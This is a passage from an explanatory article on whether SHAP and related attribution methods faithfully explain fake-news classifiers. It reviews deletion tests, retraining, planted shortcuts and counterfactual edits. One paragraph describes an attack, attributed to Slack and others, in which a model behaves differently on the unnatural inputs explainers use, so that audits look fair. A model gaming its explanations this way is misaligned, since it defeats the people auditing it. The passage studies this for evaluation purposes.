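When SHAP keeps the correlations between words, "senate" gets 40% of the credit, and a reader would wrongly infer that the classifier responds to political vocabulary. The value does reflect a real pattern in the corpus, where political stories often come from Reuters.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right kind of SHAP value depends on the question. In one test, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's details once with each kind of SHAP value, then reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from the values that break correlations, because changing a detail the model doesn't use can't affect its output. A word list meant to show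 what a news classifier uses answers the same kind of question, so it should also be based on SHAP values that break correlations.

Most of the methods behind news word lists give no credit to words the classifier ignores. The formula for logistic regression gives zero to any word with a weight of zero, and the text masker inserts placeholders without regard to the remaining words. But Kumar and colleagues describe a version of TreeSHAP that follows the correlations in the training data, although it doesn't credit inputs that appear in none of the trees. A list for XGBoost is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the version they used.

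*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which accounts for causal relationships between inputs. In its analysis of linear models, when two inputs are correlated only because they share a cause, the causal values are the same as those with correlations broken. Words like "police" and "suspect" are correlated largely because they share a cause, the article's topic, so this option would probably make little difference to a news word list. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two older options a source of controversy and compares both on US census data.

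### What happens when most of the article is missing?

The drawback of breaking correlations is that the classifier has to classify inputs that would never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. When SHAP varies the third input alone, it creates impossible combinations, and nothing in training determined what the model should output for them.

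For a transformer, the unnatural inputs are articles full of placeholders, and a token's SHAP value depends mostly on how the classifier handles them. In a 400-token article, the comparison between the full text and the text without one token has a weight of only 1/400 in that token's SHAP value. In nine-tenths of the orders in which tokens can be added, more than a tenth of the other tokens are still missing when that token is added.

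The baseline alone can make a SHAP list misleading. Suppose a classifier gives a row of placeholders a 0.9 probability of being fake, perhaps because the fake training articles contained more garbled text, and gives an intact article 0.1. The SHAP values must then sum to −0.8. Function words and punctuation may get some of that total only because they make the text look like normal prose. This might explain the punctuation marks in the DistilBERT example, though the researchers didn't test it. They noticed that punctuation was much more common among the top features when DistilBERT was wrong, and suggested that it might indicate uncertainty.

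A SHAP list can misstate what the classifier uses even though Shapley values are provably unique. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that the values depend only on the model's outputs for the simplified inputs, which here are the masked articles.

A dishonest developer could exploit the gap. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others in which a model discriminates illegally on realistic inputs but behaves differently on the unnatural inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so its explanations look fair. In principle, someone could build a news classifier that relies on the publisher when an article is intact and on sourcing words when it is full of placeholders, and the SHAP list would make the classifier look much better than it is.

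### Sampling error and retraining

Estimating SHAP values from a sample of subsets adds random error. If a word's effect varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error with 100 independent samples is 0.005. That hardly matters for a SHAP value of 0.3, but it would be about twice the largest value for the WELFake network with an LSTM, which was about 0.0025.

Averaging over many articles removes this error only if the signs are kept. If a word's effects cancel out, so that its true SHAP value is zero in every article, the signed average of its estimates will approach zero. But the average of their absolute values will be about 0.004, because errors in both directions count as importance. The bottom of a ranked list may therefore be mostly words with noisy estimates.

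A list can also change when researchers retrain the classifier. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every input). Suppose two words are nearly interchangeable, and one training run produces a model that relies more on the first word while another produces a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to put the words in opposite orders for the two models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one model, unless it leaves the pair unranked. The researchers also verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

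They found instability of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets. The effect is especially large for gradient boosting methods such as XGBoost. The first tree to use one of two correlated inputs captures most of their shared signal, leaving little for the other. In their idealized model, the favoured input's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one of two equally informative words would look about five times as important as the other, and a different random seed could reverse their positions. A logistic regression with the usual squared penalty has a single best set of weights, so refitting it to the same articles gives essentially the same list.

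This problem is different from unfaithfulness. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and the list for one trained classifier may describe that classifier well. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the order of two correlated words as a fact about news or about every classifier trained on the corpus. They propose averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable inputs as tied. This gives a more stable picture of the training method, but a newsroom that uses only one of the models still needs to know what that model does.

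### What do the general critiques prove?

Several papers argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining any complex model. Their proofs are sound but rest on assumptions that fit some news classifiers much better than others.

Kumar and colleagues object that a single number per input is informative only when the inputs contribute separately. For example, two classifiers might both output 0 for an article with neither "cure" nor "bleach" and 1 for an article with both. With only one of the words, the first classifier outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. Both words have a SHAP value of 0.5 in both classifiers, yet deleting one word from the full article lowers the output by 0.5 in the first and by 1 in the second. The SHAP list therefore can't show whether a classifier responds to each word separately or only to the two together.

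The critique barely applies to logistic regression explained in log-odds, because each word then contributes independently of the others. Kumar and colleagues themselves derive the weight-based formula for linear models with independent inputs and say that it fits the usual intuition about importance. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a critical workshop talk, similarly argues that SHAP provably works for simple additive models but averages over too much to be meaningful for complex functions of many inputs. This is a problem for explaining news classifiers, because researchers need SHAP most for transformers, whose weights they can't read directly.

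Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They considered using an input's SHAP value alone to predict how the model would respond to a small change in that input, such as whether increasing it would raise or lower the output. No rule for doing this can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a rule correctly identifies 90% of the models that behave one way, there must be models that behave the other way that it correctly identifies at most 10% of the time. The theorem also covers integrated gradients and any other method whose values sum to the prediction minus the baseline and that treats additive models in the expected way.

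SHAP values depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from the article being explained. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the article fixed and adjust it elsewhere to produce any SHAP value they choose. Two models can therefore have the same SHAP value but respond in opposite ways to the same small change in the article.

Three assumptions limit how far this applies to news classifiers. First, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to include these constructed ones, which is true of neural networks but not of logistic regression. Second, the inputs must be continuous or take more than a few values, which is true of TF-IDF values but not of tokens that are either present or masked. Third, the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce.

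The problem also occurs with masked tokens, as a two-word article shows. A word's SHAP value there is the average of its effect when it enters first and its effect when it enters second. If the effects are +0.3 first and −0.1 second, the value is +0.1, and it is the same if they are reversed. Deleting the word from the full article raises the output by 0.1 in the first case and lowers it by 0.3 in the second. So even the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show whether deleting the word would raise or lower the output.

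Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training avoids the worst cases. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used SHAP to predict how the networks would respond to changes in single inputs. The predictions were almost always close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME, which focus on small changes around an example, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so the results give reason to doubt SHAP lists for neural news classifiers but don't show how often those lists are wrong.

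An alternative to SHAP is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. One extra run, with a particular word removed from an article, is enough to show whether a news classifier needs that word there.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a different standard. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. They prove that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are yes-or-no classifiers for which SHAP gives its largest value to an irrelevant input.

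One of their examples can be restated with words as the features. A classifier flags an article as fake only if it contains "breaking" and exactly two of the words "police", "monday" and "said". An article with all four words is not flagged. Because it contains all of the last three, it would not be flagged even without "breaking", so "breaking" is irrelevant to this result. Yet "breaking" has a SHAP value of +0.17, while the other three words have −0.12 each.

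SHAP's positive value for "breaking" misleads a reader who wants to know why the article was not flagged, because the word played no part in guaranteeing that verdict. But the value is reasonable as a description of what the classifier responds to across many partial articles, because the classifier does use the word. If someone deletes "police", the classifier flags the article, and it does so only because "breaking" is there.

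The opposite failure, in which SHAP leaves out a word that plays an important part in the classifier, could matter more for topic words. In another of their examples, one input determines which of two others the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier checks for "according" if an article contains "senate" and for "said" if it doesn't. In an article with all three words, "senate" can have a SHAP value of exactly zero, even though it determines which sourcing word the classifier checks for.

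Both examples assume that each word occurs in half of all articles, independently of the others, which is not true of real news. The proofs show that such classifiers exist for any number of inputs, but not that training tends to produce them. Huang and Marques-Silva give a minimum number of classifiers for most of the failures. For a non-zero value on an irrelevant input, the minimum is roughly the square root of the number of all possible classifiers. This number is huge, but its share of the total shrinks toward zero as inputs are added. Because it is only a minimum, the failures could be common or very rare.

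A companion article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, makes a related argument with decision trees that predict how many activities a student takes part in. Only one input matters for the prediction, but someone who chooses the numbers at the tree's other endpoints can give that input a SHAP value of zero. A news classifier's probabilities come from training instead, so the example shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

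Defenders of SHAP generally accept the examples but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's original developers, replied to Kumar and colleagues that having to choose how to handle correlations is not a critical flaw, because each option is meaningful when it fits the purpose. This is a good answer to the complaint that SHAP has two conflicting definitions, but it doesn't help with interactions or damaged text, since they tested only linear models on tabular data.

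The critics have since moved closer to this position. The 2023 preprint of the article on decision trees called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but also suggested that the fault might lie in including subsets of inputs that should be left out. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function, the rule that assigns an output to each subset, and keeps the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) reports that a new value function avoids the known failures with almost no extra computing time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible replacements.

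A better value function could correct the scores for single articles, but it wouldn't fix the problem of averaging them across articles. An outlet name that determines the prediction in 1% of articles could still rank below a function word that slightly affects all of them.

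## How can one test whether a word list is faithful to the classifier?

Neural networks have no simple weights to check a word list against, so researchers test the list indirectly. They change the article, the training data or the network, and check whether the list and the classifier's output respond as they should. Each test can pass an unfaithful list or fail a faithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone who could tell by looking whether a list was faithful would already understand the classifier and wouldn't need the list.

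Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust verdicts with highlighted punctuation, although none of the highlighted tokens influenced a verdict. In the DistilBERT lists, punctuation was more common among errors, so those lists could help an editor in the same way without being faithful.

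Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is on a scale. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find an article on which the two disagree. It is more useful to know how closely they agree for a given classifier and kind of text.

### Deleting the words at the top of the list

If a classifier relies on the top words in a list, deleting them should lower its confidence, and keeping only those words should preserve it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines a score for each of these expectations. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts for article x, and let r be the top words.

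comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the earlier article with only the words "police" and "reuters", the classifier gave a 0.85 probability that it was real. That probability was 0.30 with "police" alone and 0.90 with "reuters" alone.

| Word treated as most important | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
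|---|---|---|
| "reuters" (the top SHAP word) | 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 | 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05 |
| "police" | 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05 | 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 |
| A random choice, on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row, where the words are chosen at random, is the control. Deleting any words can change the classifier's prediction, so a comprehensiveness of 0.55 means little without the random score of 0.25 for comparison.

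For longer texts, the scores depend on how many words the researcher deletes. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. On FEVER, a dataset in which a model judges whether a source text supports or refutes a claim, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.212, compared with 0.034 for random rankings. Attention weights scored 0.037, hardly better than random.

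On film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But attention scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187), so by this measure its word ranking was less faithful to the classifier, despite being more plausible.

A faithful list can also fail the deletion test. In the earlier version of the article, "washington" is a second publisher trace, interchangeable with "reuters". Deleting only "reuters" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is zero, while deleting both words gives 0.55. The sufficiency of "reuters" is still −0.05. A list with poor comprehensiveness but good sufficiency may therefore contain words that the classifier uses but that have substitutes elsewhere in the text.

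### A deletion study of Brazilian fake news

Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, ran a deletion test on four fake-news classifiers built from BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. They trained two on the FakeRecogna corpus and two on Fake.Br, one of each pair with stop words and one without. All four were at least 95% accurate. They explained 37 to 40 texts per classifier with LIME and integrated gradients, then deleted the most important word, the top two, and so on up to the top five.

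Most of the deletions had little effect. Deleting words according to LIME's rankings lowered the average confidence of the Fake.Br classifier with stop words only from 0.968 to 0.960. With integrated gradients, confidence stayed mostly above 0.92 for three classifiers and fell from 0.93 to about 0.90 for the fourth.

The exception was the FakeRecogna classifier with stop words. Its average confidence over 37 texts was 0.972 after the removal of LIME's top three words and 0.497 after the removal of the top four. Vicentini and colleagues see this as a sign that LIME's explanations are more accurate. But the average can fall that far in one step only if many texts change at exactly the fourth deletion. It is hard to see why texts with different words would do so, so the result needs to be replicated before it is treated as evidence for LIME.

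The small changes elsewhere may mean that the methods picked the wrong words, or that they picked the right ones but other words carried the same signal. The fake articles averaged 92 words and the real ones 120, so about 95% of each text remained. Verma's logistic regression likewise still worked well on ISOT without its 1,000 strongest words, although the weights had identified those words correctly. Vicentini and colleagues lean towards a similar view, that their classifiers judge the text as a whole, but they add that the explanations may be incomplete.

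A real effect can also look negligible when probabilities are near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.990 lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6, a loss of a third of the evidence for the classifier's prediction.

Vicentini and colleagues don't describe deleting random words for comparison, so we can't tell whether the top five words mattered more than any other five. A sufficiency test, which keeps only the top five words, would help to separate the explanations. If the verdict stayed the same, those words would carry enough signal by themselves, and the rest of the text would be a backup. If it changed, they might be the wrong words, or the signal might be spread too thinly for any five words to carry it.

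Another result is consistent with the signal being spread across many words. When the team treated stop words differently in testing than in training, the accuracy of three of the four classifiers fell to about 50%. The classifiers may depend on patterns in very common words, or they may fail on text unlike their training data. The second possibility is a problem for every deletion test.

### What deletion does to the text

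Deletion tests, like SHAP, run the classifier on altered text that it was not trained to classify. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token creates an input that never occurred in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and settings. Every importance score is measured as a difference from that output. Two models that learned the same thing from the data could therefore get different explanations.

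Hase and colleagues accept that, for one trained model, replacing the words caused the change in output. They object that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but random initialization can influence the score instead.

The method of deletion makes a large difference. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa by removing random tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. Using mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed words both did comparatively little damage. Setting the tokens' internal numbers to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model produces the most natural text, but it regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. This may be because the new words carried evidence of their own.

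Their remedy is to train the model on damaged text as well, by adding a copy of each example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. LIME's comprehensiveness score on FEVER also fell from 0.339 to 0.221, so part of the original score may have come from the model's erratic predictions on unfamiliar input.

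*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) develops the same idea. Its method masks the top tokens in steps, recalculates the ranking after each step, and checks that the masked text still resembles the model's training data. Both approaches require training the classifier in this way from the start, so if a newsroom applies them to a retrained copy of its classifier, the results describe only the copy.

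Even a very good sufficiency score is weak evidence that a word list is faithful. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words, kept the best-scoring set, and beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Words that are enough to produce a verdict are evidently easy to find, and the classifier may not have relied on them in the full text.

### SHAP against random deletion

*SHAP in Fake News Detection* (Guettl, 2023), a master's thesis from Vienna, applied deletion tests to SHAP explanations of BERT classifiers. It used 1,000 statements from LIAR and 1,000 headlines, averaging about 19 tokens, from a Kaggle fake-news corpus. Guettl took the tokens with the largest absolute SHAP values, replaced them with padding tokens, which normally fill up short inputs, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after replacing random tokens.

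| Tokens blanked per headline | Accuracy, top SHAP tokens | Accuracy, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.532 |

SHAP passes this test because blanking its tokens caused a larger drop than blanking random ones. But blanking five random tokens still caused a 25-point drop, compared with 35 points for SHAP's five. Without the random control, a reader would attribute all 35 points to SHAP's choice of words.

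The way the classifier handles blank text also distorts the test. With every token blanked, its accuracy was 0.505, exactly the share of fake headlines in the sample, so it evidently classified blank text as fake. Blanking could therefore change a prediction from real to fake, but it pushed fake headlines towards the prediction they already had. The test probably measured mainly how quickly blanking removed whatever made real headlines look real to the classifier.

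On LIAR, the classifier was right only 56% of the time, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Blanking five tokens chosen by SHAP lowered accuracy to 54.7%, while blanking five random tokens left it at 56.6%. A better measure is how often the prediction stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. It stayed the same for 65% of statements with SHAP's tokens blanked and 74% with random ones blanked. This measure also follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to leave correct labels out of the test, because a faithful explanation has to account for the classifier's mistakes too.

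Guettl also tested the averaged lists, which is closer to how researchers use SHAP on news corpora. Blanking the top 20% of the headline vocabulary wherever it occurred lowered the probability of the original prediction by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for a random 20%. On LIAR, however, blanking the random words lowered it more, by 0.24 compared with 0.16 for the top words.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look because random sets of words vary greatly in their effect. On the headlines, a random 30% of the vocabulary lowered the probability by 0.49, more than SHAP's top 30% did, but a random 40% lowered it by only 0.21. One set may include "the" or a frequent publisher trace, while another contains only words that rarely occur. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their random results over ten runs. An averaged word list probably needs more runs, with the random words matched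 for frequency.

### Deleting words and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) avoids the problem of unfamiliar text by training a new model after each deletion. The experimenters remove from the dataset the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, then measure the new model's accuracy. If accuracy drops further than it does after random deletions, the highest-ranked inputs were informative.

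The weakness is again redundancy. The benchmark's paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of interchangeable inputs are removed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." After "great" is deleted, a new model can learn from "liked". They therefore recalculate the importance scores after each round of deletion and retraining, so that "liked" moves up the list and is deleted next.

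Madsen and colleagues applied this version to four explanation methods and eight datasets. Their score is 0 for a ranking no better than random, negative for a worse one, and at most 100. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 57 for RoBERTa but −14 for an LSTM. For RoBERTa, it scored the highest of the four methods on film reviews (35) and the lowest on one set of artificial reasoning puzzles (−28). A method that does well on one classifier may therefore do poorly on another.

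Retraining can also leak the label. If an explanation marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, the experimenter deletes it there, but the word may remain in positive ones. The new model can then use the word to identify positive reviews. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

A more basic limitation is that the new model is not the one the list was meant to explain. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they test an architecture rather than a particular trained model. The result also depends heavily on the data. A list made without consulting a classifier, based only on how often each word occurs in fake and real articles, would probably pass, because deleting those words leaves any new classifier with less to learn from.

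The test also takes a lot of computation, since it requires explanations for the whole dataset at every round. Madsen and colleagues consider it infeasible for SHAP. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is. If a similar bias occurs with text, it could affect comparisons between methods that score single words and methods that spread credit over whole phrases, such as SHAP's partition explainer.

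### Scrambling the classifier's weights

An explanation of a trained classifier should change if its learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Guettl applied this check, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, to the same BERT models, plus one for film reviews. For each dataset, Guettl computed SHAP values for the trained model and for one of the same design with random weights.

The rank correlations between the two sets of values all lay between about −0.12 and 0.12, and no word appeared among the top tokens of both models. The survey on which the thesis relies recommends using several random models per dataset. Guettl had the computing power for only one, but the differences were clear in all three cases.

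Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on the classifier's weights. The check would catch a method that always ranked rare words first, regardless of the classifier. But a SHAP list with the least important words at the top would pass just as easily as the correct one. SHAP values are differences between the classifier's outputs, so they would probably change when the outputs did.

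The check also can't show whether a list explains anything important. Guettl prints the SHAP values for one headline, from a *New York Times* article about wines under $20. The classifier's output, apparently in log-odds, was 10.381 for the headline and 10.309 for the baseline, which leaves out the headline's words. All the words together therefore changed the output by only about 0.07, though the list can still rank them.

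In the last test, Guettl swapped about a tenth of the words in each text for likely alternatives, measured how much the SHAP values changed, and counted fairly stable values as a success. But stability is a questionable standard for faithfulness. If changing one word reverses the classifier's prediction, a faithful explanation should change sharply as well.

### Planting a shortcut

All of these tests lack a correct answer to compare the list with. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) create one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by training a classifier on a rule they invented. Their motivating example is a film-review sentence in which one method gave "eastwood" the highest importance of any token, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle, so a developer could not tell whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

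They add examples to a real dataset until it is 20% larger. Each new example is a copy of a real text with artificial tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. There are three kinds of rule:

- one token decides the label;
- a token decides the label only if a second, special token is also present;
- two tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

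For the two rules that involve more than one token, they also insert single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a single token does not show that a text is artificial.

Next, they verify that the classifier has learned the rule. On a test set in which every label follows the rule, their BERT models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore decide these predictions. An explanation passes if it ranks those tokens at the top, and its precision is the share of the top places they occupy (one place for the first rule, two for the others).

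The experiments used short film-review sentences (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the range of precision for BERT across the three datasets. "Gradient" measures how much the output changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
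| Gradient (size only) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT, but its precision on the two-token rules was only about 0.5 for an LSTM. Gradient times input was the worst method for BERT, yet it found the single token every time in the LSTM. LIME's precision also depended on how many altered copies it used. On long reviews with an ordered pair, it was 0.44 with 100 copies and 0.70 with 1,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be meaningful.

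Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. The most similar method they tested was LIME, so one might expect SHAP to find a single planted token easily and to have more trouble with pairs, but only a test with the explainer and settings used for the word list would show whether it does.

### Would success carry over to topic words?

A planted token is much more like a Reuters dateline than like crime vocabulary, because it determines the label by itself and nothing else in the text can replace it. Topic words such as "police", "suspect" and "arrested" each carry a little evidence and tend to occur together. The drop in performance from one planted token to two suggests that a method's success with the simplest rule may not extend to a signal spread over dozens of words.

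Even the right ranking is unclear. In the earlier article with ten interchangeable publisher traces, five topic words with SHAP values of 0.05 each would outrank every trace. Only five of the top ten would be traces, so scoring the list against the ten traces would give a precision of 0.5, even though every SHAP value is correct.

Madsen and colleagues consider planting shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed. But they object that a classifier may behave very differently on texts that contain the shortcut than on texts that don't, so passing the test shows only that a method can detect that shortcut. Bastings and colleagues also warn that other shortcuts might produce different results.

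Researchers could make the test more like real news by planting 50 invented words, each only slightly more common in fake articles, and counting how many appear in the list. They should test both the averaged list and the lists for single articles, since averaging can hide rare words.

Failure is easier to interpret than success, because there is little reason to trust a SHAP setup with subtler cues if it can't find one artificial token that decides the verdict. If it does find the token, the lack of an equally decisive publisher trace in the lists for single articles is somewhat better evidence that the classifier doesn't use one.

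### Where the tests disagree

The explanation method that scores best varies by test, even for similar classifiers and texts. The scores below are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Test | Classifier and texts | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ordered pair (Bastings and colleagues) | BERT, IMDB reviews | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
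| Deletion and retraining (Madsen and colleagues) | RoBERTa, IMDB reviews | 25.4 | 35.1 | – |
| Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues) | BERT with LSTM, film reviews | 0.142 | – | 0.187 |

Gradients clearly beat integrated gradients at finding planted tokens but did worse when tested by deletion and retraining. Both rows use the same all-zero baseline for integrated gradients, so the baseline can't explain the reversal, but the difference between BERT and RoBERTa might.

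Another possible reason is that the gradient scores ignore direction. In the planted test, the artificial tokens decide the label, so a method only has to detect them. A real review of a bad film may also contain praise. An unsigned score can rank that praise highly, and deleting the praise makes the review easier to classify. News articles also mix words that raise a label's score with words that lower it, so a deletion test on absolute SHAP values, such as Guettl's, could have the same problem.

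Newer comparisons have not resolved the disagreement. Vicentini and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Mersha and colleagues, which compared LIME, integrated gradients and other methods on film reviews using five language models. LIME agreed best with human reasoning and came second on consistency, robustness and contrast between classes. But agreement with human reasoning measures plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, rather than faithfulness, and a consistent and robust method can still give the same wrong explanation every time.

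Even the same score can favour different methods depending on which methods researchers compare. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness in most of DeYoung and colleagues' tests, but Hase and colleagues found sets of words that scored higher by searching for them directly. Their best search method scored 0.377 on FEVER, compared with 0.339 for LIME. Unlike a random control, such a search shows how much better a list could have scored on the same classifier.

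## How can editing or matching articles separate topic from credibility?

Once a faithful word list has shown that a classifier depends on "police", two kinds of test can help show whether the word has anything to do with credibility. Researchers can edit an article and run the same classifier again to see what it responds to. They can also change the training articles to remove a suspected cue, then train a new classifier to see what it can still learn from the data.

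In the invented corpus where most crime stories were fake, a logistic regression that used only the word "police" would give an article containing it a 71% probability of being fake. Replacing "police" with "officers" would lower that to 38% without changing whether the story is true. The edit proves that the classifier uses the word. To find out whether the word was useful only because of its topic, a researcher has to balance the topics between real and fake articles and retrain the classifier.

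### Swapping names

Wessel and Horych began with the suspicious result that a bias detector classified the bare name "Donald Trump" as biased, with a confidence of 0.531, and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased, with 0.809. They then wrote two biased and two neutral sentences for each of seven categories, such as gender, religion and occupation, and filled one gap in each with different words, which produced 1,900 sentences. The inserted word should make no difference, because the rest of the sentence determines whether it is biased.

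The detector's F1 was 0.75 with words for women and 0.68 with words for men. It did best with the names of conservative politicians (0.97) and worst with those of socialists (0.89). With general political terms, however, it did worst on right-wing ones (0.80, against 0.91 for left-wing ones). This reversal suggests that the detector reacts to particular words and has no consistent political tilt.

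With only four sentences per category, one sentence close to the detector's cut-off could produce much of a gap in F1. F1 also doesn't show whether a word made the detector more or less likely to find bias. Counting how often the verdict changes when only the inserted word changes would be a more direct measure.

Wessel and Horych also removed all names from a set of test sentences, which lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.79. They take this as a sign that the classifier depends somewhat on names. But they did not compare this with removing other words, so the drop could equally come from damage to the sentences.

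Their word list has a similar weakness. They averaged each word's LIME scores over biased sentences, and the top words, including "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", each occurred only once in the dataset. They infer that the detector focuses on rare, loaded words. But a score from a single occurrence is more likely to be extreme by chance, and they used only 100 altered copies of each sentence, which makes LIME's scores noisy.

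Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of question-answering texts with replaced names, changed "Chicago" to "Amritsar" throughout one passage, producing "Amritsar, Illinois" and the "Amritsar White Sox". A classifier might react to the oddity rather than the name. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) avoids this by excluding sentences that mention a specific event, a unique role, or another person whose relationship to the politician is too particular. That works for opinions but rules out most news reports, because a report usually describes what one identifiable person did.

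### Changing the style or the facts

Researchers can also change an article's presentation while keeping its topic and claims. In *MANTIS* (2026), a language model rewrote articles from both parts of FakeNewsNet, with instructions to preserve people, places, numbers and attributions. It gave fake articles a mainstream style, a neutral tone or a public-information framing, and real articles the opposite. Two annotators checked 60 pairs, some of them Chinese, and judged that 56 kept the claims and had the intended presentation.

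For 15% to 19% of the articles that BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa classified correctly, at least one of the three rewrites reversed the classification. These classifications evidently depended on style, which anyone with a language model can now change easily.

The opposite edit keeps the topic and style and changes a fact. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) used descriptions that the researchers wrote for the images in 100 real news items. They made four false versions of each description, each by changing a single stretch of text. A baseline detector that saw both image and text flagged only 74 of the 400 false versions, and the researchers' own method flagged 169. Both accepted every true description. Detectors that see only the text would have even less information for spotting the changes.

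*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) provides a larger set of this kind, with 1,826 paragraphs from financial news and a minimally edited version of each. One type of edit turns a possibility into a certainty. The paragraphs in each pair share a topic, an original publisher and most of their words, so a classifier that relied only on topic or publisher would label both the same way and be right exactly half the time.

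### Removing links and names from COVID-19 posts

In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues used a SHAP list to decide what to remove from the training data. Their classifier was a transformer trained first on 97 million tweets and then on COVID-19 posts from the competition that Koloski and colleagues also entered. Its macro-F1 was 98.4 out of 100.

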